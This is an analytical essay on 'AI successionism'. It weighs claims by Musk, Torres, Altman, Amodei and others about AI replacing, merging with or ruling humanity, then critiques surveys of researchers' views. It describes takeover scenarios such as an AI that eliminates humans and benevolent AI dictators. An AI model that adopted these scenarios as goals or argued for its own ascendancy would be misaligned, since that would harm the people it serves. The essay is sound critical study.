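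Critics can also use objections that are harder to avoid. Kulveit lists several in an appendix, including one about legitimacy. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery, and neither would make it right. This objection applies to violent replacement, to a handover that a few companies arrange among themselves, and to merger if competition leaves people no real choice. It doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, in which people freely decide not to have children, but that plan would need far more agreement than anyone has secured.

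Kulveit also objects that we don't understand consciousness, meaning or value very well, so replacing humanity might destroy something important that we hadn't noticed. This applies to uploading too, since an upload might lack something that nobody thought to copy. A third objection is that people could still become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand anything over. This is compatible with eventually accepting succession, so a speaker can't answer it by pointing out that succession might be good one day.

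### Musk's bootloader post

In October 2026, Elon Musk posted a fifteen-word sentence that called spreading "super intelligence" to the stars a success for a biological bootloader. Most of what people said about the post concerned things that weren't in it.

In the bootloader post, Musk may have used "super intelligence" to mean simply AI, which spacecraft could carry to the stars without anyone handing over anything. President Trump had recently signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk had announced the day before that he would use the term "SI" instead of "AI". When a user asked whether he would change a company's name to SpaceXSI, he said yes. The bootloader post replied to another user, who had pointed out that Musk was "calling it SI in 2014".

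The user was probably thinking of a tweet from August 2014. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, it began "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". Sam Altman's use of the bootloader image in 2017 was also a warning. Musk's new post sounds much more cheerful than either. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the new post as a version of his old warning, but adds that he still has concerns about AI safety.

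Musk hasn't necessarily reversed his view. In 2014 he hoped that we weren't *just* a bootloader. A teacher can hope to be more than a step in her pupils' careers and still count their success as her own. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller missed this when he wrote that Musk's endgame was now clear and that Musk thinks humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader. Musk didn't use "just", "nothing more than" or anything like them in his post.

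Gary Marcus went further when he wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, as Torres had long warned. Marcus added both the replacement and the readiness. The best evidence for his reading is that Musk describes a success without saying that humans need to be around for it. But people often leave out what they take for granted. A mountaineer who says that reaching the summit would be a great success doesn't usually add that she hopes to come down alive. However, Musk knows from his argument with Larry Page that not everyone takes human survival for granted, so the omission is more worrying from him than from most people.

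Dean Ball stayed closer to Musk's words. Five days later he asked the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, whether Musk was right that we are building "a successor species" for which humanity has been a bootloader all along. "Successor" is a fair inference from what a bootloader does, though Ball added "species". Torres writes that Ball "had the same interpretation" as Marcus, but Ball didn't say that the successor would replace us.

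Torres doesn't explicitly endorse Marcus's reading, but uses the post as the opening example in an article about "human disempowerment and human replacement narratives". The post's wording supports only the weaker conclusion that Musk approves of spreading superintelligence beyond Earth and thinks humanity could be proud of having started it. It leaves open what would happen to humans.

Musk's other statements don't settle which claim he is making either, since his hopes for Neuralink point to merger and his comparison of us to pet Labradors points to ceded control. He could clear up most of the confusion by saying whether he would still consider the outcome a success if no humans lived to see it.

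### The dispute over the label

Journalists such as Samuel now call people with positions like Musk's "AI successionists", and Torres notes that the statistician Olle Häggström has also written about "AI successionism". Torres calls the term "dangerously misleading" because it draws attention to people who would build AIs to displace us, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". According to Torres, many more people in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are transformed versions of existing humans, and some of them strongly object to AI successionism.

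Torres calls this larger movement TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism, and describes it as Silicon Valley's orthodox worldview. Torres thinks most of its members want posthumans to replace our species, so they favour extinction even if they reject AI successionism. Torres worries that readers who hear only about successionists will assume that everyone else in the industry wants Homo sapiens to last. Torres also expects more public arguments between the two camps over which kind of extinction is best, rather than whether extinction is good.

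This is a reasonable worry, because merger could also end our species if everybody took part. But Samuel did include the transhumanists, though she doesn't describe them as supporters of extinction. In Vox, she describes people at the symposium who hoped to preserve humanity in some form but "definitely not the current hardware", and says that not everyone there called themselves a successionist.

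Torres's preferred term, "pro-extinctionist", has the opposite fault. It covers both people who want Homo sapiens to disappear and people who want something that Torres predicts would make it disappear. We don't call people who like cars "pro-death", even though cars kill more than a million people a year. The term even includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades trying to stop superintelligence from killing everyone. Torres has reasons for including him, such as Yudkowsky's preference for a future of digital beings living in simulations. But the label alone would give a reader almost the opposite impression of what he campaigns for.

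### Does Torres attribute too much to Altman and Amodei?

Torres gives Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of pro-extinctionists who are not AI successionists. The case against Altman rests partly on "The Merge", which Torres takes to claim that merging is the only way to survive. Altman wrote only that merging is "probably" our best case. Torres also points out that Altman signed up with Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early. This is good evidence of what he wants for himself, but weak evidence of what he wants for others.

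The evidence about Amodei is weaker. Torres quotes an essay in which he writes that rapid medical progress might greatly lengthen people's lives and that there is "a chance" of also increasing human intelligence or radically changing human biology. Amodei adds that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. Torres explains that we will have to overcome these risks "because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal". But in the passages Torres quotes, Amodei says only that these things may be possible and could have benefits, and it is Torres who calls transcendence the ultimate goal.

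Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The charge therefore depends on Torres's two-step argument, in which Torres predicts that coexistence wouldn't last. So Torres attributes considerably more to Amodei than he said, and somewhat more to Altman.

Torres could reply that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they do. A factory owner who poisons a river is responsible, even if he only wanted to make paint, as long as he knew or should have known what would happen. But Altman and Amodei may think that humans and posthumans could live side by side, and Torres would have to show that this belief is so unreasonable that they can't honestly hold it. Torres could make the serious accusation that their plans could lead to human extinction without guessing what they secretly want.

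Scott Alexander's open letter to Steven Pinker, also from October 2026, divided readers in a similar way. In the part that Torres quotes, Alexander wants scientists to have the time and resources to make AI safe. He opposes banning smarter-than-human AI forever, which he thinks would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader, Will Solfiac, took this to mean that Alexander prefers human disempowerment through an AI utopia. Torres thinks Alexander is a pro-extinctionist. The quoted passage supports neither reading by itself, since someone can reject a permanent ban without wanting AIs to rule afterwards. But Alexander refers readers to Plan A, which he helped to explain and which includes handing most decisions to AIs, so there is some evidence for Solfiac's reading outside the letter. Torres's reading again depends on the prediction that humans wouldn't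 survive such a future for long.

### Innocent explanations

Some people shift between the claims because they don't know what will happen, not because they want to mislead anyone. A researcher who gives merger a 40 per cent chance, ceded control 35 per cent and replacement 25 per cent would be lying if they confidently predicted only one. They could be clearer by giving the percentages, and they should still say which of the outcomes they would welcome.

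Others make different claims about different periods. Someone might expect brain implants within decades, a world run mostly by uploads within centuries, and no biological humans after a few thousand years. They could consistently tell a patient that we will merge with AI and a historian that AI will replace us. Moravec, for example, predicts a comfortable retirement for humans before the wild machines take over. But if the speaker leaves out the dates, listeners may mistake the pleasant early period for the final outcome.

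The dates also affect which objections are relevant. A speaker who says that humans will eventually disappear could mean in thirty years, when most people now alive would be among the last, or in thirty thousand, when our descendants could have changed into something else so gradually that nobody noticed.

Many people also speak loosely in interviews and posts. They repeat phrases that got a good reaction before, and they answer the question they expected instead of the one they were asked. A critic who reads a transcript line by line will find shifts that listeners would have missed, and probably some that the speaker would happily correct.

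A follow-up question often shows whether someone was only speaking loosely. If the critic asks, "Do you mean that people would die out?", a person who was speaking loosely can say yes or no, or explain what they are unsure about. If the speaker instead replies that AIs are our children, and then answers a question about those children by praising brain implants, the critic has good reason to suspect that the vagueness is partly helping the speaker avoid criticism, though the speaker may not realise it. Few people have a clear view of the next thousand years, and nervousness can also make someone sound evasive.

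### Kulveit's account of why softer versions spread

Kulveit offers an explanation that applies whether or not the people making the claims are honest. He asks why, as ideas spread and change, some versions do better than others regardless of their truth. He thinks AI developers are under strong psychological tension because they know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they are helping to advance it and want to think of themselves as good people. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and struggle to reconcile the danger with a lifelong belief that technology makes things better.

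Successionism can relieve this tension because it lets developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit calls it one of the less common ideas that can help. Developers can also feel better by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. He thinks people mostly form such ideas by recombining old ones, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AIs as our children, and the belief that progress can't be stopped.

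Kulveit adds that AIs now help to spread softer versions. AI characters that claim to be conscious and form close bonds with users tend to win more attention and resources where nobody moderates them. AI companies push the other way, because they want their products to seem harmless and content to serve. In October 2025, Kulveit thought typical assistants had ended up in between, seldom speaking of replacing humans but talking about partnership, cosmic evolution and their own possible moral importance. He thought the overall effect was unclear.

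His account could also help to explain slippage, although he doesn't apply it that way. Telling people outright that their children should make way for machines will put most of them off. A version that can sound like a call for partnership to the public and a cosmic mission to enthusiasts will appeal to both. People will repeat the phrases that audiences like, so the ambiguous ones will last longest, even if nobody chose them for their ambiguity.

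One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that it is bad form to explain your opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The commenter thought someone could write almost the same post about AI safety, since people who warn about AI can also feel like heroes on the right side of history, and their beliefs also spread through friendships and social pressure. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread, and accepted that using several examples would have been better. Another commenter defended the post, saying that people who want to replace the human race are dangerous and that the post explains how someone could become one.

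The objection is a good one, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Many people believe that smoking is harmful because a doctor frightened them, but it is still harmful. Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but the arguments against it in his appendix are brief. Telling someone who finds Shiller's argument convincing that its conclusion would comfort an AI developer doesn't show them which premise is wrong. Shiller himself is a philosopher and has no AI career to feel guilty about.

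Kulveit's explanation would be more useful if it made predictions that could fail. He expects the tension to be stronger among people who work closer to advanced AI, so successionism should be more common there. But his opponents would expect the same pattern if insiders understood AI better. People who leave AI companies would provide a better test. If they had embraced succession to relieve the tension of building AI, many should lose interest in it within a few years of leaving, even without hearing a new argument against it.

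## How many AI researchers hold which view

Kulveit's prediction that successionism is more common among people who work closer to advanced AI is hard to test, because the evidence doesn't show how many researchers welcome succession. The best evidence would come from describing each kind of succession to a random sample of AI researchers and asking whether they approve of it. None of the studies below did that. In the largest survey, researchers said what they expected to happen, and the evidence about what people would welcome comes mostly from podcast guests, an online poll and conversations at parties.

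### A survey of what researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts led in October 2023, and appeared in a journal two years later. The team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for about 20,000. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to take part. Of the people the emails reached, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered.

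All respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent.

Respondents also received one of three more direct questions. The first asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years". The medians were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The share who answered at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for the first question, 51 per cent for the second and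 41 per cent for the third.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from losing control shouldn't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind. Different people answered each question, and the gap is small enough to be chance, but wording can matter enormously. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

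All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't show how many researchers expect replacement and how many expect ceded control. For example, two researchers could both answer 10 per cent even if one thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone and a 1 per cent chance that humans will survive but lose power, while the other thinks the reverse.

The wording also makes some futures hard to classify. A researcher who expects a kindly AI to rule contented humans might not count that as disempowerment "similarly" severe to extinction, and one who expects everyone to upload might or might not call the result extinction. The questions don't distinguish terminal extinction from final extinction either, so the answers don't show whether researchers expect us to have successors.

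Grace and colleagues also summarise a forecasting project that included a question about extinction alone. In 2022, AI experts in the project gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is lower than the medians for the combined questions, but the project had a few dozen AI experts at most, and the deadline was different.

More importantly, answers to the three questions are forecasts, so they don't show whether a researcher who puts a 5 per cent chance on extinction dreads it, accepts it or looks forward to it. The question about long-run effects does cover how good or bad they would be, but it uses human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who shared Shiller's view of extinction would have had no obvious way to express it.

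Some of the other questions come closer to asking what researchers want. Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. This is some evidence that most of them care whether humanity survives, but the question's examples of safety research included making AI systems easier to understand, which people could support for many other reasons. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 39 per cent chose a faster pace and 35 per cent a slower one. Someone who chose a faster pace might want medical advances and still be appalled by succession.

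Survey respondents also rated how much concern people should have about AIs with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing humans' role in decisions. More than 30 per cent chose substantial or extreme concern, but only one of the ten other scenarios received fewer ratings of extreme concern. Respondents who weren't worried may have thought the scenario unlikely or may not have minded it, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can't separate how likely respondents thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be. The question was also limited to AIs with the wrong goals, so it didn't cover the benevolent ruler that supporters of a handover have in mind.

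Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Many of the stories about successionists concern AI companies, so the survey would probably have reached too few successionists even if it had asked about approval of succession. Only about one respondent in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most of the others would presumably have had to form an opinion about succession on the spot.

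### What podcast guests said

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025, revised September 2026) examines what people had said about AI in their own words. It uses 463 transcripts with 408 speakers, taken from nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, up to April 2025.

Language models did most of the coding. Two models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. Models also labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about a particular risk, and grouped arguments with the same causal story. Truong and colleagues then sorted those groups by hand under broader questions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the final sorting.

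One of the broader questions was whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The revised version lists 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones under it. Six of the optimistic arguments are that superintelligent AI could deal with dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and three are that civilisations become more resilient by surviving such dangers. These nine aren't about succession, so the totals don't show that more arguments favour it than oppose it.

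The other eleven are closer to succession, but few if any clearly call for it. In four of them, machines carry life from Earth to other planets, even if biological humans die. In three, future generations may be people, machines or hybrids, and none of these possibilities is described as threatening. These three again group very different outcomes together.

The largest pessimistic group contains seven arguments, from six speakers, that AI will make humans obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth. Two further arguments are that machines will outlast us because they can hibernate and repair themselves. The optimists who expect machines to carry life into space give the same reason, so nearly the same forecast is counted as both optimistic and pessimistic. A speaker who predicted human obsolescence and welcomed it could also be counted as a pessimist, because Truong and colleagues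 grouped arguments by their causal story, not by how the speaker felt about the outcome.

One speaker argued that extinction through AI would be less bad than extinction through a biological disaster, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and the universe could go on doing something interesting. This argument sounds the most like successionism, but it isn't among the 36 because Truong and colleagues placed it under a different question, about whether precautions are premature. Anyone who used the protector-or-successor count to measure support for succession would miss it.

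The method is also weak at measuring approval. In the December 2025 version, speakers had left more than 90 per cent of the moral premises unstated, so the models filled them in. For the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, they added the premise "Humanity being destroyed is bad" and gave it a confidence score of 100. Yampolskiy would surely agree, but some successionists reject that premise, and a model that fills in whatever seems obvious could make them look more conventional than they are.

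Even if every argument were coded correctly, the study wouldn't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Fridman chose the guests, who include executives and other public figures as well as scientists, and one guest can supply several arguments. The study is more useful for learning which arguments well-known people make.

### Tegmark's twelve futures

Tegmark asked people what future they wanted. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve possible futures described in his book *Life 3.0*, two of which end in replacement. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans gracefully, and humans feel like proud parents whose child goes on to do things beyond their own reach, although the parents will die before they can see all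 of it.

Three others are forms of ceded control. A "Benevolent Dictator" AI enforces strict rules that most people approve of. A "Protector God" makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists. A "Zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, and they lament their fate. In two utopias, humans live peacefully beside cyborgs and uploads, so people who want to merge with machines can. In the remaining five, people confine a superintelligence, something prevents a first or second one from being built, or humanity destroys itself before building one.

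The list separates outcomes that the AI Impacts survey combined. Tegmark (2017) asked people in an online poll, *Superintelligence survey*, which of the futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrived. These questions are much closer to what we would want to ask AI researchers.

The poll, however, accompanied a popular book and was open to anyone, so the respondents were self-selected members of the public who may never have worked on AI. Tegmark published results from the first 14,866 people, more than five times as many as answered the AI Impacts survey, but a larger sample doesn't make up for self-selection. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its poll on the US presidential election and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon, who lost 46 of the 48 states.

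Even if every respondent had been an AI researcher, the answers would also be hard to interpret because "Descendants" is described as a future in which the people who give way are happy about it. Someone could choose that future and still reject replacement in a world where most people wanted to stay.

### Invited rooms and unnamed speakers

Samuel reported in Vox on Faggella's symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Guests needed an invitation, and Samuel could attend only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and the audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk about passing on the flame of consciousness. About two dozen people then went for drinks, where Samuel met the biologist who wanted to merge humans with AI and the company researcher who could accept humanity's disappearance.

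Samuel's report is good evidence that at least one researcher at a major AI company would accept replacement. But it can't show how common that view is, because people who like the idea of a worthy successor are more likely to be invited to a symposium about one, and more likely to go. If only 1 per cent of the 20,000 researchers on the AI Impacts mailing list agreed with Faggella, that would be 200 people, enough to fill a hall, so the hall could be full whether support was 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

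Faggella, the organiser, suggested that the symposium's audience was unusual. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could remain just a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The remark was partly a joke, but Faggella had little reason to understate support for his own cause.

People may be franker about an unpopular view in private conversations if they won't be named. But readers can't find out how senior the company researcher is, compare his remark with anything he has written, or ask whether he stands by it. He also said only that he was "okay with" humans not surviving, not that he wanted it.

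Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. In the Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot excerpts, Price calls it "a niche position" with influential believers. The two writers may not disagree much, since a view can be rare among researchers and still have supporters who run companies or advise governments.

Lanier estimates that believers are few but well placed, which fits both descriptions. He is a researcher at Microsoft and has met many people in the field, so his impression has some value, but he gave no figure. He also told Price that such sentiments were a staple of conversation whenever AI researchers got together. Both claims can be true, because people may often discuss a shocking idea that few of them believe.

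Lanier was estimating support for the belief that humans should "get out of the way" because it is unjust to favour them and AIs would have a superior consciousness. His estimate therefore covers support for replacement, but not for merging with AI or letting it govern. It and Teslo's much higher estimate of support for a handover in the AI safety community could both be right.

### What a better survey could ask

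AI Impacts already gives different wordings of a question to random groups of researchers, and a survey about approval could do the same. Researchers in one group might say whether they would welcome, accept or oppose a future in which people have freely chosen to have no more children, the last humans have died of old age, and conscious AIs live on. Other groups would judge the same future with one change, such as AIs that aren't conscious or a government that forbids people to have children. Comparing the groups would show how much each detail affects the answers. Separate questions could cover merger and ceded control.

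Such a survey could detect even a small minority. About 660 people answered the AI Impacts question with the 100-year limit. If as many read each description and 5 per cent of them welcomed the future it described, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. That margin accounts only for sampling error. The researchers running the survey would also need to persuade more people at AI companies to answer, and some who welcome human extinction might not admit it even anonymously.
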